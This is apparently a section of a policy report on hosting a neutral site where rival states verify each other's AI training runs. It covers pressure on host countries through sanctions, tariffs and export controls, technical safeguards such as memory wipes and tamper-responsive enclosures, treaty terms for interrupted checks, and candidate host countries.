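Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court, booked a hotel in France through Expedia, an American company, and lost the reservation 12 hours later, according to EenVandaag's *Internationaal Strafhof staat onder zware Amerikaanse druk, maar zet door*. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, had her credit cards cancelled. Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* (2026) reports that Khan said he had lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft disputed this, so it is weaker evidence than the cancelled cards.

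An International Criminal Court official has said that in early 2025 more than 90% of the court's work depended directly or indirectly on American companies, according to Asser Institute's *[Explainer] US sanctions against the ICC* (2026). The court has since replaced Microsoft's office software with a German product and paid some salaries in advance. Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* (2026) reports that a contract with a French insurer has ended, and that a medical project for victims is more than a year late because a partner organisation withdrew over the sanctions.

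Banking is the most urgent problem. The International Criminal Court uses a Dutch bank, ABN AMRO. *ABN Amro caught in crossfire amid ICC sanctions* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the bank could face heavy American penalties if it kept the court as a customer after April.

The Dutch government has promised to protect the court but had not found a way to do so by early December 2026. Its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told parliament that arranging the court's payments was "challenging", according to ANP's *Kabinet wil binnen paar weken oplossing betalingsverkeer ICC*. Amnesty International and the human rights federation FIDH want the European Central Bank to open an account for the court, as Common Dreams' *Human Rights Groups Demand EU Protect ICC From 'Financial Strangulation' by Trump* reports. The EU could also apply its Blocking Statute, which forbids European companies to obey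 certain foreign sanctions. James Patrick Sexton, who studies sanctions at the Asser Institute, doubts this would work because he expects most companies to accept an EU fine rather than lose access to the American financial system.

The United States describes the six months before April as time for the court's members to address American concerns. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) calls the arrangement an ultimatum that would let Washington decide whom the court can prosecute. In November a Dutch organisation, The Rights Forum, claimed that the Netherlands was talking to American officials about limiting the court's powers. The claim rests on anonymous sources, according to The New Arab's *Netherlands reportedly working with US to strip ICC of key powers*. ABC Color's *Países Bajos alerta de 4 meses “cruciales” para proteger a la CPI* (2026) reports that Berendsen did not comment on the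 claim when he addressed the members in December, but said that any solution must respect the court's treaty.

The court is still working. The trial of Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, opened on 30 November with Guillou as one of the three judges.

### What sanctions would do to a pending check

Suppose the United States put the site's operator on its sanctions list on the sixth day of a check, with about eight days left. The chips would keep running, and the check could probably finish with the fuel, parts and people already in the building, but American employees might have to stop work at once. Over the following weeks, the bank might block the payroll and the insurer might cancel its cover, and the site might then be unable to start another check.

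Sanctions on individuals could affect the pending check more directly. A technician due to sign the verdict next week could lose her bank cards this week, and her replacement would know why and might fear the same treatment. Immunity from the host's courts would not help either of them, because no court would be involved.

A verification site would have one advantage over the ICC, which the United States has never joined, because A and B would both be parties to the site's founding agreement and could promise not to sanction it. They should also put that promise into their domestic law. The ICC now depends on licences that the American government can change at any time.

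Rivals may also act together against a neutral body. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin declared after a summit in Shenzhen that the ICC and "other similar bodies must not abuse their jurisdiction", according to JNS's *Trump, Xi and Putin issue ‘peace declaration’ at historic summit*. The ICC is seeking Putin's arrest. A referee would face less risk of this because it would have no power over people and would normally disappoint only one side at a time. But if A and B both decided to exceed the training limit, neither would have much reason to protect the referee.

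### Tariffs on the host's exporters

A great power can also threaten something the host cares about more than the site. In August 2025 the United States imposed a 39% tariff on many Swiss goods, compared with 15% for the EU. Trump used the same emergency powers law as for the ICC sanctions and cited the American trade deficit with Switzerland as the reason. The Swiss government replied that it had abolished its industrial tariffs in 2024 and that almost all American goods entered the country duty-free.

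Switzerland did not retaliate. On 14 November the two governments announced that the rate would fall to 15%. In return, Swiss companies were to invest $200 billion in the United States by the end of 2028, and Switzerland would admit limited amounts of American meat duty-free. In February 2026, six months after the 39% rate took effect, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law does not authorise tariffs. American presidents can still impose tariffs under other laws.

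The dispute shows how quickly a large customer can inflict economic harm on a country that disagrees with it. It did not concern anything Switzerland hosted, so it does not show that the Swiss would give up a verification site to protect their watchmakers. If B threatened such a tariff on the sixth day, the host might ask the site to "postpone" the verdict while it negotiated. No agreement between the host and the site would forbid the tariff, and the host would be under pressure to find a lawful reason for the delay.

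### Nexperia, where the pressure came from both sides

Nexperia, headquartered in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. It belongs to Wingtech, a Chinese company that the United States put on its export blacklist, the Entity List, in December 2024. On 29 September 2025 the US Commerce Department extended the blacklist to companies at least half owned by a listed firm, which would have included Nexperia.

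The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had applied in this way before. His order let him block or reverse decisions by Nexperia's management but left Wingtech as the owner. He said serious mismanagement threatened the supply of chips and the survival of important technology in Europe. Within days, at the request of other Nexperia executives, a court in Amsterdam suspended the Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and put almost all of Wingtech's shares in the company under independent management.

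Wingtech accused the Dutch government of geopolitical bias. Court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would almost certainly need a new chief executive to escape the blacklist. Karremans denied that he had acted under American pressure. The papers prove that the Dutch knew what American officials wanted, but not that they acted for that reason.

China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which packaged about 70% of the company's chips. Carmakers soon warned of shortages, and Honda cut production. After Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce at the end of the month, the United States suspended its ownership rule for a year and China began to allow exports for civilian use. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. In February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered a full investigation into the company and kept Zhang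 out of his job.

A similar order at a verification site could leave A's company as the owner of its chips while a Dutch official decided who ran them. The Camp Zeist treaty's ban on interference by "executive" action would probably prevent this on the premises, but it would not protect a supplier elsewhere in the country. If the host took control of the firm that maintained the site's machines, A could refuse to let the firm's engineers back in, and the check would stop even though no one had interfered with the site itself.

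### Export licences for chips, parts and software

The Nexperia case also shows that a state can punish a host by withholding components. A verification site would be vulnerable to this because its best chips would come from very few companies, most of them American.

Since October 2023 the United States has required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China, much of the Middle East and some other countries. It has also required one for any buyer whose headquarters or parent company is in China, wherever the chips go. The site's legal form could therefore determine who needs a licence. An international body in Geneva would be less likely to need one than a Chinese data embassy there. An American data embassy in Saudi Arabia might need one because of its location.

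These rules change often. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that capped advanced chip sales to most of the world and exempted 18 close allies, but not Switzerland. The cap would not have applied to orders of up to about 1,700 leading chips a year, so a Swiss site with 1,000 chips might have been able to open. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply with it. A year later the site might have faced another set of rules. The Commerce Department can also suspend or revoke a licence it has already granted, without notice.

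An American export-control exception allows one-for-one replacement of parts in some lawfully exported equipment, but not upgrades. Drivers that a chipmaker publishes for anyone to download are generally outside the controls, but private updates and technical support may need permission if the recipient is restricted. An isolated site needs few updates anyway, and A and B would want to inspect each one before installing it, since it could contain spying software.

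The site would still be subject to American rules if it used Chinese chips. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using certain Ascend chips from the Chinese company Huawei could break American export law, because their makers had probably used American technology without permission. Cankaya's design calls for clusters with different suppliers. If one cluster contained Ascend chips, the site might need American approval to run China's half of the check.

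China has similar powers. Its Export Control Law of 2020 lets the government require licences to export goods on a control list and impose temporary controls on other goods for up to two years at a time. In October 2025 the government announced that foreign-made products containing small amounts of certain Chinese rare earths would also need a licence, with case-by-case review for those used to make advanced chips. It suspended this measure for a year under the same truce that eased the Nexperia dispute. A site that relied on such a truce would be exposed if either government stopped renewing it.

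### If one rival stops supplying the site

An export ban would hardly affect the check that is already running. If 5% of the chips failed each year and nobody could replace them, the site would have about 857 left after three years, and the same check would take 17 days instead of 14.5.

The ban would matter much more when A moved to a new generation of chips. If the site's old machines could not reproduce the new chips' results exactly, the site could check A's old training runs but not its latest one. A single outdated cluster would prevent a verdict, because under Cankaya's rule nothing leaves the room unless all the clusters agree.

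State B could exploit this if it made A's chips. B could refuse to sell the new model to the site, preventing A from proving that it had kept to the limit, and then complain that A's claim was unverified. The agreement should therefore treat a state's refusal to license equipment for the site as a breach by that state, like a refusal to send data.

A host can lose its operator even after all the chips have arrived. Richardson and colleagues observe that a government can regulate computers already installed abroad through the companies that run them. In their data, American companies were the only identified source of operator investment in 26 countries, and Chinese companies in eight, though they warn that the Chinese figures are probably too low. Even so, if the host hired a foreign cloud company to run the site, the United States would be more likely than China to be able to order that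 company to stop.

### Where immunity clauses stop

The agreements for CERN, the CTBTO, Camp Zeist and Estonia's servers mostly restrict what the host's officials may do. They have much less effect on companies, and none on governments that have not signed them.

| Lever | What existing agreements offer | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Priority in a shortage (CTBTO, Camp Zeist) | Estonia's agreement has no such promise |
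| Data cables | Bans on censorship, and some on interception | A private network company can end its contract |
| Customs | Free import and export of equipment (CTBTO) | Slow paperwork, and other countries' export licences |
| Visas | A duty to ease entry (CERN) | The host can cite its security |
| Staff prosecution | Immunity for official acts (CERN) | Private conduct, and all staff under Estonia's agreement |
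| Covert access | Inviolable premises and archives | Stray signals and equipment that was rigged before delivery |
| Notice to leave | A period of one or two years in some agreements | The notice itself is lawful |
| Foreign sanctions on staff or banks | Nothing | The host can only try to soften the effects |
| Tariffs on the host | Nothing | The host has to bear the cost or give way |
| Export bans on chips | Nothing | Only a promise by the supplier's own government would help |

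Some hosts have kept their promises under pressure. In 1987 the US Congress passed a law to close the PLO's observer mission at the United Nations, and the attorney general ordered the mission to shut. The International Court of Justice advised that the United States had to accept arbitration under its headquarters agreement with the UN. In June 1988 a federal judge in New York, Edmund Palmieri, ruled that Congress had not clearly meant to override that agreement. The government did not appeal, and the mission stayed open. The agreement protected the mission because an independent court could apply it and the law Congress passed was not explicit enough to prevent that.

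The Netherlands and Belgium would each have lost something they valued by giving way to pressure. The Netherlands has so far stood by the ICC because its constitution requires the government to promote the international legal order, and because The Hague owes much of its standing in the world to its courts. Belgium resisted using Russia's frozen reserves mainly because it feared having to pay for the consequences.

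Switzerland settled the tariff dispute because its exporters were losing money every week, and Karremans suspended his Nexperia order once Chinese exports had resumed and the carmakers' supply was at risk. A verification site would employ perhaps a few dozen people and earn the host almost nothing. If a great power threatened the host's largest industry, few voters would probably defend the site unless the host had a larger interest in keeping it, such as a reputation that brought in other business.

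## Safeguards for the day the host fails

States A and B can't stop a foreign government from raiding the building or cutting its power, but they can make sure raiders would find very little and prepare to finish the check somewhere else. Protecting the secrets is mostly an engineering problem, while moving the check depends mostly on the treaty's terms.

### Keeping little at the site

The simplest safeguard is to hold no weights, code or training data between checks. During a check, A can deliver its data in small portions. In the sizing example, the site repeats 1,000 of A's training steps, each starting from a 12-terabyte checkpoint. Delivering all the checkpoints at once would put 12,000 terabytes of A's secrets in the building. If A instead delivers them one at a time, and the machines erase each before the next arrives, a raid can seize only one. That checkpoint may still be almost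 as valuable as the finished model, but the rest of the training history stays with A.

This needs no new hardware, but moving the data safely is still an unsolved problem. A must also keep its own records until the check is over. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that provers could store sensitive data for only a short time, perhaps days. That would be risky here, because an interrupted check may resume weeks later. Deleting the records early would also save little money. At a 2024 price cited in the report, $90 for a two-terabyte drive, the drives for 1,000 checkpoints would cost about $540,000, which is little compared with the cost of a large training run.

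### Keeping the results in both capitals

The results need to be recorded outside the building as well. If the only log of finished steps is inside, a host that blocks access to the building also takes control of the log.

In Cankaya's design, a splitter in the outgoing optical fibre gives both rivals the same hashes, and each stores its own copy. The site could send its log the same way. His devices do not timestamp what they send, because a dishonest device could hide information in the last digits. Instead, each side records when a hash arrives. He also suggests that the devices could sign a short hash covering everything sent so far. If someone dropped an entry, the next signed hash would not match the entries received.

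Parts of this already exist. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, has used 60 commercial devices to copy and time-stamp its network traffic. Researchers have largely solved how to hash traffic at full speed, but Cankaya knows of no commercial product that does it.

The parties would also have to decide when results leave the site. Releasing a single verdict at the end would reveal the least to B about A's model, but a raid on day 13 could then destroy nearly two weeks of work. If the site sends out each result as soon as it is ready, a raid would destroy only the step in progress, but the risk of leaks through deliberate errors is slightly higher.

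### Wiping the memory and proving it

After a check, A will want proof that the machines no longer hold its weights. An on-screen message is not enough, since B could have written a program that reports an empty memory without emptying it.

The engineering firm Amodo Design has been testing a better method, which samdorey describes in *Memory Wipes*. Its purpose is to let a verifier check a prover's machines, but at a neutral site A could use it on the machines that had held its weights. It works as follows:

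1. A sends the machine a short random number.
2. The machine uses that number to calculate a very long series of other numbers, and fills its whole memory with them.
3. A asks for the numbers at randomly chosen places in the memory and allows about a thousandth of a second for each answer. That is long enough to look a number up but too short to calculate it again.

If the answers are correct and on time, the series fills the memory and leaves no room for A's weights. All the machines have to be full at the same time, or someone could move the weights between machines ahead of the wipe.

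Amodo Design first tested wiping on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, where it overwrote an attached drive and more than 1,900 megabytes of the computer's two gigabytes of memory. It then measured speeds on a server with Nvidia H200 chips and used them to estimate that wiping a tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips would take about 43 minutes, or more than 24 hours if the tray's disks had to be wiped too. It has not reported wiping a whole cluster.

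A site could avoid the longer wait by leaving disks out of the machines that do the calculations, as in Shavit's trusted cluster. One checkpoint needs 12 terabytes of memory, and a thousand AI chips have several times that much.

The method can't wipe all the memory, because each four-chip tray needs some for its own basic software. Amodo Design hopes to keep this below one gigabyte per tray. If it succeeds, a site with 1,000 chips, or about 250 trays, could still have up to 250 gigabytes left unwiped, about 6% of the weights in the example. Network switches also have memory, and the firm has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

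Nobody will have 43 minutes in a raid, so the machines would have to overwrite their memory within seconds, without proving it to anyone, and then cut their own power. Cutting the power alone would be less reliable. Researchers led by a team at Princeton University showed in 2008 that ordinary memory chips can hold their contents for seconds or even minutes after losing power, and longer if chilled.

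Encryption would reduce the amount of data that needs to be overwritten. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements for protecting AI models, calls for chips that keep data encrypted everywhere except inside the chip. A raider who took the cables, drives or other parts would get only unreadable data, provided the machines had deleted the keys.

### Enclosures that react to an intruder

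An enclosure can start the erasure automatically. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) distinguishes tamper-evident hardware, which shows afterwards that someone has interfered with it, from tamper-responsive hardware, which immediately deletes its secrets or destroys itself. A would need the tamper-responsive kind to protect its weights, since evidence of a break-in would only help it in a later dispute.

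*Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* (Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2025) considers a similar problem, in which organisations that distrust each other put their servers in one rented building, where the landlord can reach all of them. It proposes "tamper-proof cages" with sensors that would clear the memory, cut the power or physically damage the server if someone broke in, but leaves the design of these cages to future work.

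Smaller enclosures of this kind have existed for decades, mainly to protect processors that handle encryption keys. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) counts four devices, made by IBM and Private Machines, that have the highest rating under the American security standard FIPS 140. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although an older IBM model did fail. It is unclear how well they would resist a state.

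AI chips are harder to enclose because they give off a lot of heat and exchange data with each other very quickly. Cooling and cables have to pass through the enclosure wall without giving an intruder a way in. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists tamper-proof server enclosures among the things engineers still need to develop.

One possible design has a fine electrical mesh in its walls and derives an encryption key from the mesh's exact electrical properties. Cutting through the wall would change those properties and ruin the key. The design needs no battery, but measuring the mesh can take seconds, so the enclosure would also need sensors that react within milliseconds.

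An enclosure could make the chips less worth stealing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests deleting a key that a chip needs to start. A host that seized the chips would then be unable to use them unless someone leaked a way to restart them.

An earthquake or a clumsy engineer could set off a sensitive enclosure by accident, and a host official could set it off deliberately to stop the check without going to court. If the response destroyed the chips, one false alarm could close the site for months. It would be safer for the enclosure to erase the memory automatically but leave the chips intact unless both rivals had agreed to disable them.

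### Guards and cameras from both rivals

Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon be able to build hardware that fully resists tampering by a highly capable state, so he also wants cameras, sensors or even vetted guards. At a neutral site, each rival could post its own guards.

These guards could not fight the host's police, and the treaty should not require them to. They would check the visitors' papers, call both governments, record what happened and start the erasure if the enclosure had not already started it. A's guards should be able to erase A's data without B's permission, because otherwise B could leave the weights exposed by not responding.

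Cameras and seals have the longest record of use. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, uses cameras that show whether anyone has tampered with them. It also checks facilities for hidden rooms and pipes during construction, and A and B could do the same before any secrets were brought in. Seals are less dependable. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that some Cold War seals can apparently be broken, and recommends combining several kinds of protection.

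### A second site and other treaty terms

If the host closes the site, A and B need another one. Researchers have written little about this, so the terms below are mostly adapted from the older treaties.

The second site should be in another country, since one government or court could close two buildings in the same country on the same day. It also has to be ready before the host fails, to avoid a delay like the one before the Lockerbie trial.

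A and B could run both sites all the time, with 500 chips in each. If one closed, the other would carry on at half the speed, and the parties would already know it worked. But running both would expose A's weights in two countries during every check. Keeping the second site on standby would avoid that, though the parties would have to pay for a full set of chips they hoped never to use. Neither arrangement would help much against a great power that could pressure both hosts or sanction both operators.

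The treaty should also give A and B the right to remove their equipment at any time, including during a dispute with the host. The CTBTO can already take its equipment out of Austria without restrictions. For A and B, this right would mainly save money and prevent the host from keeping the monitoring devices. They could not use the removed equipment immediately, because once it has been out of sight, neither can be sure that nobody has altered it.

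A notice period must be longer than a full verification cycle, which includes the training run, the check and any dispute about the result. With three months' notice, A could begin a six-month run knowing that the site would close before anyone could check it. Estonia's 24 months would probably be enough. The period should also allow time to open a replacement site.

Arbitration would have to be much faster than in the existing agreements, where appointing the arbitrators alone can take months. A and B could name an emergency arbitrator in the treaty, along with an outside official who would appoint a substitute within a day if the arbitrator were unavailable. Commercial arbitration already works at this speed, and under the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce's rules an emergency arbitrator normally has five days to decide. An arbitrator's order would not necessarily bind the host's courts, so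 the treaty should also require the host government to tell any court involved, within 24 hours, that the site is immune.

### What an interrupted check should count as

The treaty also has to specify how to treat A's claim if the host stops the check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* observes that states could presume a violation when a prover refuses to cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, or treat the refusal itself as a breach of procedure. Those rules make sense when A refuses to send its data, but they are much less fair when A has cooperated and the host country has blocked the check.

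If an interrupted check counted as a pass, A would have a reason to get the host to interrupt it. Suppose 1% of A's training record is false. A full check of 1,000 random steps would almost certainly find a false one. But the site checks only about 69 steps a day, so A would have about a 50% chance of getting through the first day undetected, and could then pass by persuading the host to cut the power.

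If an interrupted check counted as a failure, B could also benefit from causing an interruption. It could threaten the host with a tariff, wait for the site to close, and then accuse A of breaking the agreement. An honest prover would have no defence and would probably refuse to sign a treaty with such a rule.

It would be better to record no result and require both states to resume the check at the second site. A would fail the check if it did not deliver its data there by a fixed date. B would lose the right to challenge that training run if it did not send its inspectors. The host's behaviour would not count for or against either state.

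If A knew the whole list of steps to be checked in advance, it could arrange an interruption just before a false step came up. The site should therefore draw each step only when it is ready to check it. If the check stops after a draw, the second site should begin with that step, so that A can't avoid the check of a false step by having the host shut down the first site.

Even under this rule, A may gain time from the delay if it can use the new model while it waits, and B may benefit if A has to leave the model idle. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists a precautionary pause, in which the prover switches off some or all of its AI data centres, but only for extreme cases because of the cost. After one interruption, A could keep using the model, and B could gain the right to check extra steps from A's next run. After a second, the check could move to A's own data centre, under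 Cankaya's on-site design. A would then have to let B's devices in, and B would have to work on A's soil. Neither would like that, so both would have some reason not to interfere with the host.

### A court seals the site on day 3

Suppose A and B have adopted all these measures and keep a second site on standby. The first site is running the two-week check from the sizing example. A supplier claims that A's largest AI company owes it money and persuades a judge in the host state that the company owns the chips. The treaty makes the equipment immune, so the judge should refuse to act, but he orders bailiffs to seal the building until a hearing in three weeks.

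The bailiffs arrive at noon on day 3. The site has finished 172 steps and is running the 173rd. The guards explain that the treaty forbids entry and call both capitals, and one of A's guards starts the erasure. The machines stop the step, overwrite their memory and delete their keys. If the bailiffs wait outside for about 45 minutes, A may be able to get proof that the memory is empty. If they force the door, the machines cut their own power, and A has to rely on the machines' design and whatever the cameras recorded.

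By evening the seal is on the door and everyone has left.

| | What it holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| State A | Its weights, code and data, all the hashes, and a signed log of 172 results | Possibly, proof of the erasure |
| State B | All the hashes and the same signed log | Results for the other 828 steps |
| Host state | The building and 1,000 chips | A's weights, and the keys needed to start the chips |

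On day 4 the government tells the court that the site is immune. On day 8 the emergency arbitrator orders the host to remove the seal. The court is independent and keeps to its hearing date, so the seal stays on.

Without waiting for the court, A and B send inspectors to examine the second site, which takes several days. The check resumes there on day 10, starting with the step the bailiffs interrupted. The remaining 828 steps take 12 days, so the check's verdict arrives at the end of day 21, about a week late.

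The court lifts the seal on day 24. A and B get their chips back, but nobody they trust has watched the building for three weeks. They have to inspect or replace every machine before using it again, and until then they have only one working site. A also can't be certain that the host learned nothing before the bailiffs came, since erasing the weights on day 3 would not remove a copy made on day 2.

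Without a second site, A's secrets would be just as safe, but B would have only 172 results. If all of them were clean, B could be 95% confident that no more than 1.7% of the training record was false, or about 17,000 steps out of a million. The full check would have lowered that limit to about 3,000 steps. Even the weaker limit holds only if the interruption had nothing to do with A, which B might not believe.

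These measures therefore protect A's secrets better than they protect B's chance of getting an answer. The machines can erase A's weights in seconds without anyone's permission, but to finish the check, A and B need electricity, inspectors and a government that will let them work. Better protection for the secrets can even make a check easier to stop, because a host that only wants to delay the verdict can do so by setting off the alarm.

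## Which countries both rivals might accept

The United States and China are the two countries most likely to need a neutral site, and they would have to agree on a host. Switzerland, Austria, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Kazakhstan and India each have something in their record that might make them acceptable to both.

### What the two governments would check

Military ties matter most in choosing a host, because a country that has a defence treaty with one rival, or houses its troops, would have a strong reason to help that rival in a crisis. Most treaties and bases are public, so both sides can check them.

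A country's record on sanctions matters almost as much, because an asset freeze can stop a site without anyone breaking in. The main concern is whether the country has joined sanctions that the UN Security Council did not order, because the United States and China can each veto Council sanctions.

Trade figures show how badly each rival could hurt the host, but dependence on chips hardly distinguishes the six countries, because all of them get their best AI chips from American companies. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A cluster in Geneva that used American chips to repeat part of a Chinese training run might need an exemption from these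 rules.

A site with 1,000 chips draws a little over a megawatt of electricity, which any of the six countries could supply. The parties would need a host with plenty of spare power only if they wanted to repeat whole training runs, since the 145,000 chips in the earlier example would draw at least 145 megawatts.

They would also look at the country's experience as a host, its exposure to attack, and whether both powers have already chosen it for talks. Of these, the record of talks is the easiest to check and to overrate.

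### Where American and Chinese officials have met

American and Chinese trade negotiators met in five foreign cities in 2025 (Global Times, *China, US hold candid, in-depth, constructive talks on economic, trade issues*, 2026). They met twice more in third countries in early 2026, in Paris and then in South Korea (People's Daily Online, *China, U.S. hold candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges in S. Korea*, 2026). The eighth round was in New York and included the first AI dialogue under the trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

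| Date | Place | Meeting |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Geneva | Trade |
| June 2025 | London | Trade |
| July 2025 | Stockholm | Trade |
| September 2025 | Madrid | Trade |
| October 2025 | Kuala Lumpur | Trade |
| October 2025 | Busan, South Korea | Trump and Xi agree a trade truce |
| March 2026 | Paris | Trade |
| May 2026 | South Korea | Trade |
| May 2026 | Beijing | Trump and Xi agree to start an AI dialogue |
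| 20 September 2026 | New York | Trade and AI |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Washington | Trump and Xi agree on an AI dialogue and an incident channel |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump and Xi discuss AI, among other subjects |
| 23–24 November 2026 | Beijing | Farm trade |
| 27 November 2026 (planned) | Not announced | AI dialogue |

The date of the last meeting comes from a Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that officials would meet in Shenzhen in November to discuss AI risks (星島日報's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026)). It remains unconfirmed whether the exchange planned for 27 November took place.

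Of the six candidates, only Switzerland appears in the table. The two governments have also relied less on third countries as their relations have improved. Every AI discussion in the table whose location is known took place in the United States or China.

Hosting talks is weak evidence of neutrality. Seven countries other than the United States and China hosted rounds of their trade talks, and five of them (Britain, Sweden, Spain, France and South Korea) are American military allies. China's willingness to negotiate there does not mean it would trust those governments with its secrets.

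Delegates at a two-day meeting bring their own interpreters and guards, and they take their papers home. If the host listens in, it learns negotiating positions that may be out of date within weeks, whereas a copy of a model's weights could stay valuable much longer. The next meeting can also take place somewhere else, but a verification site is much harder to move.

The New York round took place at the headquarters of JPMorgan Chase, an American bank, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). China's willingness to meet there does not show that it would keep its best model there.

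### The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal

Rival states have occasionally agreed on a country to host a lasting arrangement. In November 1979 Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage, and the United States froze about $12 billion of Iranian assets. The two governments would not negotiate face to face, so diplomats from Algeria, which already represented Iran's interests in Washington, carried proposals between them.

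On 19 January 1981 Algeria issued two declarations that Iran and the United States had accepted, and the remaining 52 hostages left Iran the next day. The declarations created a tribunal to settle financial claims between the two countries and their citizens. Each country would appoint three of the tribunal's nine members, and those six would choose the other three. The tribunal would sit in The Hague "or any other place agreed by Iran and the United States".

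The declarations do not explain the choice of The Hague. The city had long experience of international arbitration and a building for it, the Peace Palace. But the Netherlands belonged to NATO, so Iran accepted an American ally as host. The Dutch government had no say in the decisions, which probably helped.

Iran also had to put $1 billion into an account there to pay successful American claimants, and to top it up whenever the balance fell below $500 million. A subsidiary of the Dutch central bank held the account in the name of Algeria's central bank, which could pay a claim only after the tribunal's president confirmed the award.

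The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal began work in the Netherlands with few written promises from the Dutch government and no headquarters agreement. When a translator sued over his dismissal, the Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 1985 that the tribunal was immune under customary international law. A verification site should not depend on a court to recognize its immunity.

The tribunal's worst early crisis came in September 1984, when two Iranian judges physically attacked a Swedish colleague and the tribunal suspended its hearings for months. It survived, awarded American claimants more than $2 billion, and was still working on claims between the two governments four decades later. But both sides had strong reasons to keep it going, since Iran wanted its frozen assets back and American companies wanted to be paid. The tribunal also handled money and legal papers, which are much less sensitive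 than the weights of a rival's best model.

The Netherlands would find it harder to win China's trust today because it restricts exports of chipmaking machines to China and the Nexperia dispute continues. Relations have not broken down, however. El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that the Dutch and Chinese foreign ministers issued a joint statement supporting international rules for military AI and a role for the United Nations. This is not enough to add the Netherlands to the six countries.

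### The uranium bank in Kazakhstan

The other precedent involves the United States and China more directly. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, a fuel for nuclear power stations, at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan. A country that can't buy fuel because of a political dispute can apply to the IAEA for some. The reserve is meant to give countries less reason to build enrichment plants, which can also make material for bombs.

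The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, offered $50 million for the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank in 2006 if governments gave another $100 million. The United States contributed about $50 million, and the EU, the UAE, Kuwait, Norway and Kazakhstan also paid. Kazakhstan's president volunteered his country as the host in 2009. The IAEA's board approved the plan in December 2010, and the agency asked its members for offers of a site.

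Kazakhstan had good credentials for hosting the International Atomic Energy Agency's reserve of low-enriched uranium at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant. It had given up the nuclear weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union, and in 1994 it had let the United States remove about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from the same plant. It also had a large uranium industry and staff who knew how to handle the material.

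Under the host agreement of August 2015, the IAEA owns the uranium and decides who receives it. Kazakhstan promised to keep it safe and secure, respect the agency's legal immunities, and cover running costs such as electricity and heating. Because Kazakhstan is landlocked, the agency negotiated transit agreements with Russia in 2015 and China in 2017. The first fuel arrived in October 2019, almost nine years after the board's decision.

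The United States helped pay for the uranium bank, and China agreed to let the uranium cross its territory. This is stronger evidence of which host both might accept than any round of talks, because both powers supported a lasting arrangement in the same third country. However, the uranium belongs to neither of them and contains no secrets. If someone stole it, the agency would notice the loss and could buy more, whereas copying a model could go unnoticed and a replacement would not undo the theft. The bank is therefore a better precedent for a register of hashes than for a trusted cluster.

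### Switzerland after the sanctions of 2022

Switzerland belongs to no military alliance and hosts no foreign bases. It has represented American interests in Iran since 1980 and has had a free trade agreement with China since 2014. The United States and China chose it for their AI talks in 2024 and for the first round of their 2025 trade talks. The evidence that both governments are comfortable meeting in Switzerland is more recent than the evidence for any other candidate.

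China's main worry would probably be how Switzerland treated Russia. Four days after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Swiss government adopted the EU's sanctions. It later immobilised more than 7 billion francs of the Russian central bank's reserves. Russia put Switzerland on its list of unfriendly countries in March. In August it refused to let Switzerland represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, saying the Swiss were no longer neutral. Russian officials also objected to Geneva as the venue for UN talks on Syria's constitution, and a round planned for July 2022 did not take place.

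Supporters of a stricter policy then forced a referendum. Their Neutrality Initiative would have written "perpetual and armed" neutrality into the constitution. It would have barred sanctions against countries at war, except UN sanctions and measures to stop others from evading sanctions (Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative*). Russia urged the Swiss to vote yes, according to Business Standard's *Swiss voters reject bid to enshrine stricter neutrality in constitution*. On 27 September 2026, 70.15% of voters and all 26 cantons rejected the initiative, on a turnout of 47.06% (Fakti.bg's *Swiss Foreign Minister Ruled Out Rejecting Neutrality After Referendum*).

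Swiss foreign minister Ignazio Cassis said that the country remained neutral and could still decide on economic sanctions case by case, according to The Korea Times' *Swiss voters reject tighter neutrality rules that would have curbed NATO cooperation* (2026). Lukas Reimann of the Swiss People's Party, which had backed the rejected initiative for tighter rules, said his party would need to act again if the government adopted tougher sanctions. The debate over neutrality may therefore return in the next international crisis.

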